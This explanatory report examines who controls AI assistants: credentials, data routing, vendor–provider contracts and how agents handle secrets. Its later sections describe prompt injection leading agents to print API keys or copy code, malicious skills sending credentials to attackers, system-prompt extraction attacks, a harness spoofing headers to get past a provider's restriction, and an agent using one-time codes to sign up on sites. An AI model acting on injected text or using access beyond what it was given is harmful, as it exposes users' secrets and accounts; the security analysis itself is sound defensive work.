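# Who Controls an AI Assistant: Credentials, Telemetry and Model Changes Among Users, App Vendors and Model Providers

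## The parties and the path of one request

An AI assistant is a program that takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out with the help of a large language model. The most familiar assistants answer questions in a chat window. An agent is an assistant that can also open files, run programs and change documents until it has finished a task. Most assistants depend on one company that writes the app and another that runs the model, and the user's employer may have rules for both. How they divide the work determines who can read a request, who can cut off access, and who can change the model while people are using it.

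A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay the same as people use the model. To produce text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a likely next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process. The input text is the prompt. The context window is the largest amount of text, prompt and answer together, that the model can handle in a single run. The model keeps nothing between runs, so anything it needs from an earlier message must be included in the prompt again.

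A model cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a command and the folder to run it in. Separate software called the harness reads the message, runs the command and puts the output into the next prompt. The harness also builds the prompts and keeps the history. The AI company Anthropic makes this distinction in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

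### Four roles

The user is the person or organisation that gives the assistant its tasks. The app vendor makes the app through which the user reaches a model. The model provider runs the model and answers requests to it, but is not always the company that trained it. For example, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub offers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in its coding assistant, Copilot. Moonshot publishes the weights, and GitHub and Microsoft run the model on their own infrastructure in the United States, so customers' prompts do not go to Moonshot, according to GitHub's hosting documentation.

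The operator is whoever writes the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions that go to the model with each request and that the user usually never sees. Anthropic trains its models to treat operators and users differently. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that reach Claude through its programming interface, typically to build a product. Claude should treat their messages roughly as an employee treats a manager's, following reasonable instructions even when no reason is given. It should trust a user's messages a bit less, as it would those of an adult member of the public.

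One person or company can fill several of these roles. Anthropic makes Claude Code, runs the model behind it and writes the default system prompt, so it is vendor, provider and operator at once. A developer who replaces that system prompt, which Claude Code allows with a command-line option, takes over much of the operator's role. Someone who builds an app and uses it alone is both operator and user, and Anthropic's rule in such cases is to go by the person's role in the conversation. Employers can also impose settings on their staff's copies of Claude Code that the staff cannot override.

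In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) add the cloud company that owns the machines, which they call the "cloud operator" (a different party from the author of the instructions), and the tool providers, whose outside services an agent calls during its work. They worry that confidential input passes through a chain of loosely coordinated parties, so one party's mistake can leak data even when everyone means well. They propose specialised hardware that shields the agent's work from the cloud company.

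### A request to fix a payment test

A developer works on the code of an online shop. This morning, an automatic test that checks whether refunds are the right amount started to fail. She opens the assistant in her code editor and types "fix the failing payment test". As her request goes to the model and the answer comes back, control of the assistant depends on whose credential goes with the request, who keeps a copy, and who chooses the model and its settings.

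The harness first builds a prompt, and very little of it comes from her. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulation of a comparable bug fix, about 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything. The system prompt takes 4,200 and the project's instruction file 1,800. The rest is personal preferences, notes from earlier sessions, a description of the machine and lists of available tools. The user's request then adds 45 tokens. Her terminal shows none of the material loaded before her request, though she can open and edit some of the files that supply it.

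*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex labels each message in a prompt with a role that indicates its priority: system first, then developer, user and assistant. Codex writes a developer message about which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. Project instructions and the user's request go in at the user level. OpenAI's server then assembles the final prompt. The software on the developer's machine supplies the tools and the standing instructions, but the server decides their order and controls the content of the system message, which has the highest priority. A provider can therefore give its own text priority over anything the vendor or the user has written.

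Next the harness attaches a credential. Often this is an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, but it can also be a token that the app received when the user logged in. If the account belongs to the developer, she pays for the request and can cancel the key. If it belongs to the app vendor or her employer, the account holder can end her access to the model without consulting her. The provider can refuse requests from any of these accounts.

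The request then leaves her machine and may pass through the vendor's server or a gateway before it reaches the provider. A gateway is a server between the app and the provider that forwards, records or redirects requests. In Codex, the address requests go to is a setting, so a company can send them to any server that accepts the same format. Encryption protects the request in transit, but a server that has to read the request to forward it can also keep a copy.

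When the request arrives, the provider checks the credential and may screen the content, which can affect who keeps what data. Copilot customers who choose Claude Fable 5 have to accept that Anthropic retains their prompts and outputs to run classifiers that detect harmful use. GitHub's agreements with the companies that host the other Claude models limit retention more tightly. GitHub also passes prompts and answers through its own content filters, so two companies may inspect the same payment-test request.

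A developer can choose the model from a menu, though her organisation may have set the default for new conversations. If she selects "Auto" in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, software estimates how complex each request is, checks which models are available and sends the request to one of them. According to VS Code's documentation, she can see which model was used by hovering over the answer. The documentation describes the model, harness and access provider as related but separate choices, and the access provider determines login and billing. A developer can therefore keep the same editor and model while billing and the power to refuse service move to a different company.

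The settings sent with the model's name also matter. One is effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. A gateway such as LiteLLM can translate these settings, as its *Cursor integration* illustrates. When the code editor Cursor asks for a model called "claude-opus-5-thinking-high", LiteLLM strips the ending, forwards "high" as the effort level unless the request already sets one, and applies the company's budgets to the plain model name. The developer's choice of chat model doesn't cover everything the app does. VS Code, for example, uses small models in the background to write chat titles and commit messages (the notes that describe a code change). By default these are Copilot's built-in models, whatever the developer has picked for the chat (Cinnamon, 2026, *Use your own language model key in VS Code*).

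For the payment test, the model's first answer is probably a tool call. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical order for such a job: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The harness executes each call on the developer's machine, where Claude Code can run any command she could, within the permissions she has set. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary message instead of a tool call, for instance to report that the refund test now passes.

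The user's one request therefore becomes a series of requests to the provider. The simulated bug fix contains eight tool calls: four file reads, a search, two edits and a test run. If the model makes them one at a time, the app sends the provider nine requests. Codex resends the whole conversation with each request, so under that design the first file the agent reads would be sent eight times. By the end of the simulated fix, the context holds nearly 20,000 tokens, of which the user typed 45. The file reads account for 6,900, and she sees each one only as a one-line notice.

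Bolin concedes that resending everything makes the volume of data sent grow with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI accepts this partly because storing the conversation on its server between trips would conflict with its promise to some customers not to keep their data. The history must still be stored somewhere, and Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to an unencrypted file in the user's home folder, so the fullest record of the payment fix may be on the developer's own laptop.

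### Six common arrangements

The request to fix the payment test can take any of six common routes.

Under vendor-managed access, the developer signs in to the app vendor, and the vendor calls the model on its own account. GitHub Copilot works this way by default. A request for a Claude model may go to Amazon, Google or Anthropic. The terms on retention and training come from GitHub's agreements with those companies, and the developer is not a party to those agreements.

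With bring your own key (BYOK), the app calls the model on the user's own provider account, but requests may still pass through the vendor's servers. The 2025 version of Cursor's *API keys* stated that the company does not store the key but receives it with every request, because its servers build the final prompt. A 2026 reply in the forum thread *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?* confirms that users cannot bypass those servers, even when the model runs on their own server. Raycast's *Bring your own key* gives similar reasons for the same design, including a single interface to several providers and the ability to fall back to another model.

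With BYOK, requests can also go directly from the user's machine to the provider. Copilot's apps do this when a user enters her own key, and in VS Code the direct route works without a GitHub account or a Copilot subscription. If a company instead enters one key centrally for all its staff, their requests pass through GitHub. GitHub recommends this setup to most organisations because employees never handle the key and the company gets full usage reports.

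In the provider's own app, vendor and provider are the same company. Claude Code's harness normally runs on the developer's machine and sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic keeps them for a period that depends on the type of account, according to its *Data usage*. In the web version, the harness runs on a machine that Anthropic manages, with a copy of the shop's code.

An employer can rent a model through its own account with a cloud company such as Amazon. Amazon's Bedrock service runs copies of models in accounts that the model makers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. However, certain models on Bedrock require the customer to choose a mode that lets Amazon share data with the model's maker, according to AWS's *Data retention*. ServiceNow's *Bring your own key for third-party AI provider integration* describes how a customer can route requests from ServiceNow's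 business software through its own cloud account and decide which model version each of ServiceNow's model names refers to. The app vendor may still receive some data. When Anthropic's desktop app is set up to use the employer's cloud account, it sends conversations only to the endpoint the employer chose, but by default it also sends Anthropic crash reports and other operational data, according to Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress*.

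The last and shortest route is to run an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, on the developer's own machine. VS Code can work with such a model entirely offline, so no provider can see the request or withdraw the model. In exchange, she needs powerful hardware and has to rely more on her own judgement. For example, the managed local model that Copilot supplies, which requires a GitHub login, is a 52.8-gigabyte download and needs 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to VS Code's documentation, local models may lack the safety filters of Copilot's cloud models and may be easier to mislead with malicious instructions. That risk is greatest when the agent acts without asking first, as it might if she left it alone to fix the payment test.

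## Access to the model: keys, logins and who can withdraw them

Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the provider checks a credential before the model answers. For the developer with the failing payment test, that credential determines who pays, which contract covers the shop's code, and who can stop the assistant halfway through the fix. Four kinds of credential are common.

| Credential | Who can see it | Who pays the provider | Whose terms bind the provider | Who can end access |
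|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's key | The vendor | The vendor, which charges the user | The vendor's contract with the provider | The vendor or the provider |
| User's API key | The user, and the vendor if the key passes through its servers | The user, by the token | The user's own agreement with the provider | The user or the provider, and the vendor if it handles the requests |
| Subscription login | The app that holds the token | The user, through a monthly plan | The user's plan or the employer's workspace | The user, the employer or the provider |
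| Company's cloud account | The company's administrators, and the vendor if they share it | The company, through its cloud bill | The company's agreement with the cloud company | The company or the cloud company |

If the request passes through the vendor's servers, the vendor's own privacy terms apply too.

### How each credential works

By default, GitHub Copilot and Cursor use the vendor's key to access the model. The developer never holds this key, so she can't leak it or use it in another app. If the provider ends its contract with the vendor, all the vendor's customers lose that access at once, even if they did nothing wrong.

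To use her own API key, the developer opens an account with the provider, creates a key on its website and pastes it into the app. The provider charges her for each token, so an agent that works for an hour costs far more than a single question. If she stops trusting the app, she can delete the key without asking the vendor. Until she deletes it, anyone who copies the key can use the model at her expense.

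A subscription login lets an app draw on a monthly plan the user already pays for. It relies on OAuth, a standard way to give software access to an account without giving it the password. According to OpenAI's *Authentication*, Codex opens a browser window, the user logs in, and the browser returns an access token to Codex. Codex renews the token before it expires, so the user rarely has to log in again. It keeps the token in the operating system's credential store or in an unencrypted file, which OpenAI tells users to treat like a password. For machines without a browser, OpenAI suggests copying that file from a machine where the user has already logged in. A thief who copied the file could presumably use it in the same way.

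A user can revoke an OAuth token but has to know where to do it. ChatGPT has a page where people can review and log out of their active sessions. According to OpenAI's 2026 release notes for business customers, the page does not cover Codex's command-line sessions or ChatGPT logins used only for other companies' services.

The choice of login also changes which data rules apply, even when the app, model and code are the same. When a developer signs in to Codex with ChatGPT, her ChatGPT workspace's permissions apply, along with its retention settings if it is an Enterprise workspace. When she uses an API key, her API account's retention and data-sharing settings apply. An employer can require one login method, and Codex logs the developer out and exits if her credential doesn't match.

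When a company uses the model through its own cloud account, its administrators decide who may call the model, and the charges appear on its cloud bill. The legal protections may differ. Under Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code, a customer's existing commercial agreement applies whether requests go to Anthropic directly or through Amazon's or Google's cloud. But the version of Anthropic's healthcare agreement that relies on special privacy settings for patient data does not cover requests sent through a third-party cloud or a gateway. A hospital that moved Claude Code to its cloud account would have to get that protection elsewhere.

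All four credentials give access only to the model. An assistant that reads email or changes code in an online repository needs separate credentials for those accounts.

### Three forms of bring your own key

With "bring your own key", the user pays for the model, but the app vendor still handles her prompts unless her own machine calls the model provider.

Some vendors store the customer's key. OneSchema sells software that imports and cleans up business data, and its *Bring your own LLM keys (BYOK)* explains how an administrator enters the key in the company's dashboard. OneSchema encrypts the key, uses it only for that customer's AI calls and never displays it again. The customer's own agreements with the provider apply, including rate limits and any terms on medical data. The calls appear to start on OneSchema's servers, since it accepts a custom model address only if the public internet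 can reach it. OneSchema's description of requests as going "directly to your provider account" is therefore accurate about billing, but the vendor handles both the key and the data. A stored key can also be used when no user is present, for example in an overnight import.

Other apps keep the key on the user's side and send it with each request. TanStack, which publishes open-source tools for building web apps, documents this design. The key is stored in the user's browser, encrypted if the browser supports passkeys and otherwise held in memory for that tab only. When the user sends a message, the browser attaches the key to the request in a separate header. The app's server reads the key, makes one call to the provider and discards it. While handling the request, the server can read both the key and the prompt. TanStack warns developers not to write the raw key to their logs, but users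 have to trust developers to follow this advice.

TanStack also lets a developer configure the server to use its own key when the user hasn't supplied one. The same chat window can then run on either the user's account or the developer's, with different terms for the data.

Cursor belongs in this group because it receives the key with every request but does not store it. Some users bring a key for more privacy but may get less. According to Cursor's *Bring your own API key*, the company's zero data retention policy, a commitment not to store prompts and answers after responding, does not apply to requests made with a user's own key. Cursor advises teams that rely on this policy to use the built-in models instead. A vendor with many customers can negotiate terms that a single developer may not get. Anthropic, for example, does not offer zero data retention to every organisation.

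Users who supply their own key may still have to pay the app vendor. On Cursor's team plans, most requests to other companies' models carry a fee of $0.25 per million tokens, even when the customer pays the provider separately. On an older version of the team plan, the fee comes out of a monthly allowance. If the allowance runs out and the team has switched off extra spending, Cursor blocks requests made with the team's own key until the next billing cycle, even though it didn't issue the key and doesn't pay for its use.

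When the user's machine calls the provider directly, the vendor never receives the key or the prompt. Copilot in VS Code does this with a key that the user enters. Raycast, a launcher app for computers, makes an exception to its usual routing for OpenRouter keys and sends those requests straight to OpenRouter. OpenRouter is itself a gateway to many providers' models, so these requests bypass Raycast but still pass through an intermediary.

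Cursor lets users change the address to which it sends OpenAI requests, but it still sees the prompts, even if a company enters the address of its own gateway. For this reason, Prem, which offers confidential access to models, does not support Cursor. The gateway must also be open to the internet, because Cursor calls it "from its backend, not from your machine", according to LiteLLM. Users can check an app by watching its connections. In *How to use cursor directly with only my model API?*, a network monitor showed no direct traffic from Cursor to the user's own model server.

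Of the three forms, only the direct call sends the prompt without passing it through the vendor. The vendor's program still reads the key on the user's machine and may send the vendor other data.

### The contract between OpenAI and Cursor

In 2026 Cursor's users nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because of a contract between OpenAI and Cursor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI lab xAI, announced in June that it would buy Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. It completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, and their custom agreement gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change in Cursor's ownership.

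OpenAI used that right on 28 August. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, it proposed to shut off access on 12 November, which it called the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep the models it already had but would receive no new ones. OpenAI wrote that it could not be "confident that SpaceX will use our technology within our terms of service" because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), the admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. OpenAI added that it would face a new level of accountability for how people used Astra, its next and more capable model.

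OpenAI's complaint was about other companies with the same owner as Cursor. It did not accuse Cursor of breaking any rule, and it praised Cursor's team. OpenAI's worry was plausible, because a popular coding tool handles a great deal of model output, which can be used for distillation. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to leave. It sells Codex, which competes with Cursor, and Musk had sued it for $150 billion and lost earlier that year. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision turned model access into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. The public record doesn't show how much each motive counted.

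Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, replied on X that his team was talking with OpenAI to resolve the matter. He also played down the loss, citing a figure of 5%. Engadget describes this as the share of Cursor's customers who use OpenAI's models, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes it as the share of model traffic. A customer who sends OpenAI one request a week would count fully in the first measure but hardly at all in the second. Musk wrote, "I couldn't care less." Within hours, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised more computing power for Claude models in Cursor.

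Users who wanted to stay with OpenAI's models could enter their own API key, but this would have restored only part of what they had. OpenAI's help page on the change explained that a key works for chat and agent tasks that run in the desktop app. It does not work for:

- Cursor Tab, which completes code as the user types
- Auto, which picks a model for each request
- cloud and background agents, which keep working away from the user's machine
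- automations
- Cursor's command-line program
- the interfaces through which other software can call Cursor

With her own key, the developer could still have asked an OpenAI model to fix the payment test while she sat at her laptop, but she could not have left the job to one of Cursor's cloud agents overnight. Cursor's own page is stricter, limiting OpenAI keys to "standard, non-reasoning chat models". Under that limit, she could not have used reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

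OpenAI offered two other routes. A company could connect Cursor to OpenAI's models through its own account with Amazon, Microsoft or a gateway, though this had the same gaps as a personal key. Or a developer could install OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor and sign in with ChatGPT. The extension did not depend on Cursor's contract, because the login belonged to the user. It let the developer keep using OpenAI's models, but replaced Cursor's agent with OpenAI's.

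OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without naming a new cutoff date, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face*, by the French technology site Clubic. SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build on 30 November, and OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes the public terms. OpenAI's models stay in the product, which also gains the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the price or explained what the protections are.

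OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic relays two unconfirmed guesses from the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may want the revenue before it sells shares to the public, and SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

Cursor's users had 76 days' notice of a cutoff that did not happen, but users of Windsurf, another coding tool, had much less warning. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf "with less than a week of notice", according to a Windsurf statement quoted by VentureBeat. Windsurf had to tell its free users to bring their own keys, and it did not restore direct access for paying users until weeks later. A provider can also block particular customers inside a vendor's app. In January 2026 staff at xAI found that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor, and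 Cursor told them that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against its major competitors. Seven months later xAI and Cursor had the same owner, and Anthropic was promising that owner's product more capacity. Access depended on business relations between the companies, and the app's users had no say. A government can also order a provider to withdraw a model, regardless of the contracts.

### Subscription plans in other companies' tools

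A provider can decide which software may use a subscription login, even though the user's own contract with the provider seems to give her more independence. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite decisions on this.

The dispute began over the difference in price between subscriptions and API keys. A subscription costs the same each month up to its usage limits, but the provider charges for every token on an API key. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted by VentureBeat, estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, compared with $200 for Anthropic's Max plan. Developers of other harnesses wanted their users to have the cheaper rate. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, got it by sending the same identifying headers as Claude Code, so Anthropic's server treated its requests as coming from the official program.

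In January 2026 Anthropic blocked this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, explained that unofficial harnesses caused bugs and unusual usage patterns that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. Anthropic's abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to reverse the bans.

On 4 April Anthropic also stopped subscribers from using their plans with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. This time the reason was cost. An OpenClaw agent working unattended can make thousands of model calls a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend for the most popular open-source* (2026).

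Under Anthropic's legal terms for Claude Code, subscription logins support "ordinary use of Claude Code and other native Anthropic applications". Developers who build their own products must use API keys or go through a cloud company. They may not add a Claude.ai login to those products, send requests through a user's subscription for that user, or collect and store users' login tokens. Anthropic reserves the right to enforce these rules without prior notice.

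The rules let a hosting platform install Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, for its customers, who may sign in there with their own subscriptions. The platform must not modify the program or remove any of its login methods, and it may not pay for its customers' usage or resell it.

By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 2 May 2026 that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. The Next Web put the cost at $23 a month, with $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $3 for a hosted management service, and estimated that the same work would cost hundreds of dollars on an API key. Two weeks later Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, announced that ChatGPT subscribers could run OpenAI's models in Zed's own agent with the same usage they get in Codex. Zed contrasted this with Anthropic's announcement that it would bill credits for its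 Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, separately from subscription limits, and with Copilot's upcoming switch to charging by usage.

OpenAI has since built a more formal system. *Sign in with ChatGPT*, its help page on the feature, describes two separate permissions. The first gives a partner app only the user's name, email address and profile picture. Initial partners include GitLab, Notion and Vercel. The second, which only some apps request, lets the app draw on her ChatGPT plan. She can refuse it and still sign in. If she agrees, she can cap how much the app uses, and the app does not get her conversations or ChatGPT's memory of her. Sharing a plan, including any extra credits she has bought, "is off by default and requires your opt-in", according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. An employer's administrators can block the sign-in for particular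 apps, but it is on by default for organisations that have set no policy.

Through this arrangement, OpenAI also records which outside application a person signs in to, what permissions she approved, and technical details such as her IP address and device. OpenAI still decides who may take part. It launched the arrangement with a limited set of partners, and other developers have to fill in an interest form. OpenAI already had ties to OpenClaw when it opened ChatGPT plans to the project. It had hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February and was funding the foundation that took over the project.

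Critics of Anthropic's policy object mainly to being tied to one tool. Subscribers have to pay by the token instead of a flat price unless they use Anthropic's harness, with the default instructions and rate limits that Anthropic sets. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". But another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or retroactively billed their owners at API prices.

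Anthropic's support argument explains only part of its rule. Anthropic allows third-party harnesses when users pay with an API key, though those harnesses can have the same bugs. Cost explains the rule better, because Anthropic forbids combining a flat price with a harness whose pace it doesn't control. There is also a security case for keeping login tokens from other companies. Researchers found more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet without any login, and a breach at Moltbook, a social network for such agents, exposed 1.5 million API tokens. Anthropic's ban on collecting tokens would limit such losses, but limiting them doesn't require banning the harnesses themselves.

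OpenAI's policy gives users more choice of harness for now. The Next Web compares it to phone companies subsidising handsets to win subscribers. A developer who comes to rely on the cheap rate depends on OpenAI continuing to offer it. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed subscribers about a reduction to its $200 plan, which includes a Codex allowance, and then cancelled the change, according to *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*.

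## Access to the user's accounts and secrets

The keys and logins that pay for the model don't give the agent access to the user's other accounts, some of which it needs for the payment test. Suppose the test creates a charge on the payment company's test server, refunds it and compares the two amounts. To run it, the agent needs a key from the payment company. To submit the fix, it needs write access to the shop's code on GitHub. Access to the developer's email may also help it find a notice that the refund rules changed. The developer can paste a secret into the chat, leave it in an environment variable, delegate access through OAuth, or keep it in a vault that makes the call without showing the model the secret.

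### A key pasted into the chat

Pasting a key into the chat takes a few seconds and works with every assistant. The developer types "fix the failing payment test" and adds the key on the next line. The harness sends both to the model provider, through any servers along the route. It also saves the message in its history, which Claude Code keeps unencrypted on her laptop. When the model outputs a command to run the test, the harness runs it and sends the conversation again with the result. If the job takes nine requests, as the simulated bug fix would, and the harness resends everything each time, it sends the key nine times. It sends the key again if she reopens the conversation the next day to ask about something else.

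Copies of the key also appear outside the conversation. The model may put the key in the command that starts the test, and the command goes into a log. If the payment server rejects the request, the error message may include the key. The model may also write the key into a settings file and commit that file to GitHub with the fix. Some assistants save notes for later sessions, and those notes may contain the key.

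*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can disclose an API key, often because of a prompt injection, which is text in a web page or file that the model mistakes for an instruction. Whoever receives the key can then do anything it allows, from any machine, because the payment server accepts it from anyone who presents it.

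Once the developer has pasted the key, every company that kept a copy of the prompt also has the key. It stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it, and many API keys have no expiry date. Deleting the chat doesn't cancel the key, so she has to cancel it at the payment company, create a new one and install that wherever the shop's software used the old one. People often don't do this. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research that found many secrets in public GitHub repositories were still valid long after programmers had published them.

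### Environment variables and agent skills

Programmers usually keep keys out of their code by storing them in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to the programs it starts. The payment test can read its key from one, so the developer doesn't have to type it into the chat. But every program she starts on her machine can then read the key, including the agent and anything the agent runs. Removing the variable stops new programs from reading it, but she has to cancel the key at the payment company to disable copies elsewhere.

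An environment variable reaches the model once a program prints it, because the harness puts the program's output into the next prompt. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with skills, which are add-on packages of written instructions for the model and scripts for the agent to run. A skill that runs on the user's machine can read the same variables and settings files as the agent, without asking permission for each one.

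The study drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 that were on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. Searches of the skills' text and code narrowed these to 3,156 suspicious ones. The researchers ran these with Claude Code on isolated machines that held fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material with a hidden instruction, such as one to output the key. Three reviewers then checked the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed 1,708 separate issues in 520 of them, 3.1% of the sample. Carelessness caused the issues in 437 skills. The other 83 skills were malicious. One of them, a weather skill, read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

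Debug output and similar exposures caused 1,007 of the 1,371 careless leaks (73.5%) and 59% of all 1,708 issues. Programmers often print a value while testing to check that it is right, and some forget to remove the line before publishing. On an ordinary computer the text appears in a terminal, but in an agent it joins the conversation, where it is handled like a pasted key. One skill for Google's office software printed the user's login tokens in full, so a later request to show them would have revealed them.

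Chen and colleagues call 466 of the 520 skills exploitable, meaning that a credential appeared somewhere while the skill ran. The study doesn't show that anyone stole these credentials. It also counts published skills rather than installations, so an abandoned script counts as much as a popular one.

Of the 520 affected skills, 107 had credentials written directly into their files, and some of these also leaked credentials while running. About 72% of these cases showed signs of AI-assisted programming, but it is hard to say whether AI tools made the mistake more likely because there is no matching figure for unaffected skills. After the researchers reported the problem, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that other people maintain separately. A developer can't delete a key from someone else's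 fork but can cancel it with the service that issued it.

Operators make a similar mistake when they put their own keys in a system prompt, because users can often extract the prompt. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They asked each app questions to extract its system prompt, repeating each question ten times. They counted a leak when the developer confirmed it, or when at least seven of the ten answers agreed and two researchers accepted the result. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 leaked their prompts, and the rate was above 80% on every platform.

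About 17 of the leaking apps (1.6%) revealed what the researchers class as access secrets. Fewer may have exposed an actual key, since the class also includes private server addresses and system identifiers. The prompt of one popular travel-planning app contained the developer's key for the map service Amap. Anyone who extracted the key could have used the service at the developer's expense, and the app's users cannot cancel such a key.

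About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions for the model to keep the prompt secret. An operator can avoid leaking the key by keeping it in the code that calls the map service, because the model only has to send a route request.

### Delegated access with OAuth

OAuth, the standard behind subscription logins, can also connect an assistant to other accounts. When the developer connects GitHub, GitHub opens its own login page and lists the permissions the app is requesting, such as reading or changing code. If she agrees, GitHub issues a token limited to those permissions. The app or its vendor's server holds the token.

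Many services issue two tokens. The app sends the access token with each request, and that token may expire within hours. The refresh token obtains new access tokens and can last for months, so the connection usually continues until the user ends it. She can do that from the service's list of connected apps without affecting her other apps. Cancelling a pasted key, however, stops everything that relies on it. A short-lived access token gives less protection if the refresh token leaks with it, and the Google skill printed both.

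A valid token shows that the developer once connected the app to GitHub, but not that she wants the particular change the agent is about to make. Suppose a stranger leaves a comment in the shop's repository that tells the agent to copy the code elsewhere. If the agent obeys, GitHub allows the request because the token is valid. Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on the subject and calls for systems to check each tool call, when it is made, against what the user delegated for the task. A single token granted at setup can't provide that check. The review found few documented deployments that reliably trace and limit an agent's actions from end to end.

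A user who lets an assistant read her email may also be letting it into accounts that she never connected. Instinct, an invite-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, takes errands by text message and WhatsApp. OKdiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp* reports that it can connect to a user's Google calendar and Gmail inbox. Libero.it's *Un nuovo assistente AI può vedere schermo, tastiera, posizione e messaggi* describes a case in which the agent took one-time verification codes from incoming messages and used them to sign up on other websites. Many services also send password-reset links by email.

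The company that runs the account can also end the access. Amazon banned Muse, a personal agent from Meta, from its store in October 2026, citing privacy and security risks. It complained that Meta had not told it in advance that the agent would use the store, according to The Indian Express' *Instinct fixes WhatsApp disruption* (2026). Muse's users could presumably still shop there themselves.

### A vault that makes the call

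A vault stores a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI describe the vault their company sells. For each outside service, the vault has a record called a connector, which contains the service's address, the credential and the method for attaching it to a request. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited outside access, and receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the service's address, software outside the sandbox adds the credential.

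With this design, the developer stores the payment company's test key once and then types only "fix the failing payment test". The model asks to run the test. The test sends its refund request without a key, the vault adds the key on the way out, and the payment server accepts the request. If the test reports that the refund is one cent short, the model corrects the rounding. The prompt, the history and the logs contain the connector's name and the test result, but not the key. If a hidden instruction tells the agent to print the key, it can't, because it never receives the key.

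Whether a user's secrets stay separate from an agent depends on where the agent runs. An unlocked password manager on a developer's laptop would not protect secrets from Claude Code running in the same session, because the agent can use the manager just as the developer can.

Kenney and colleagues tested the boundary on 27 September 2026, in Corvic's production system. They wrote code that looked for credentials from inside the sandbox, and fixed the expected outcome of every check beforehand. In one experiment the code had a connector for GitHub, in the other a connector for FRED, an economic data service. The 16 checks covered seven areas, and all 16 passed:

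- **GitHub:** the code held no credential, but a request to GitHub came back with the account's identity, so the vault had logged in for it.
- **Sandbox:** the researchers found no secret in the 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually keep credentials.
- **Other websites:** three echo services, which send back whatever they receive, showed no credential in the requests. OpenAI's server rejected a request for lack of a login, even with the GitHub connector attached.
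- **Cloud machine:** two internal addresses from which a program can sometimes obtain cloud credentials did not respond.

The FRED connector kept its key hidden, but the login failed. FRED requires the key in the web address, and the connector was configured to send it in a header, so FRED refused the request. The researchers scored this failure separately from the security checks. Because of it, GitHub is the only service for which the test shows both that the login worked and that the key stayed hidden.

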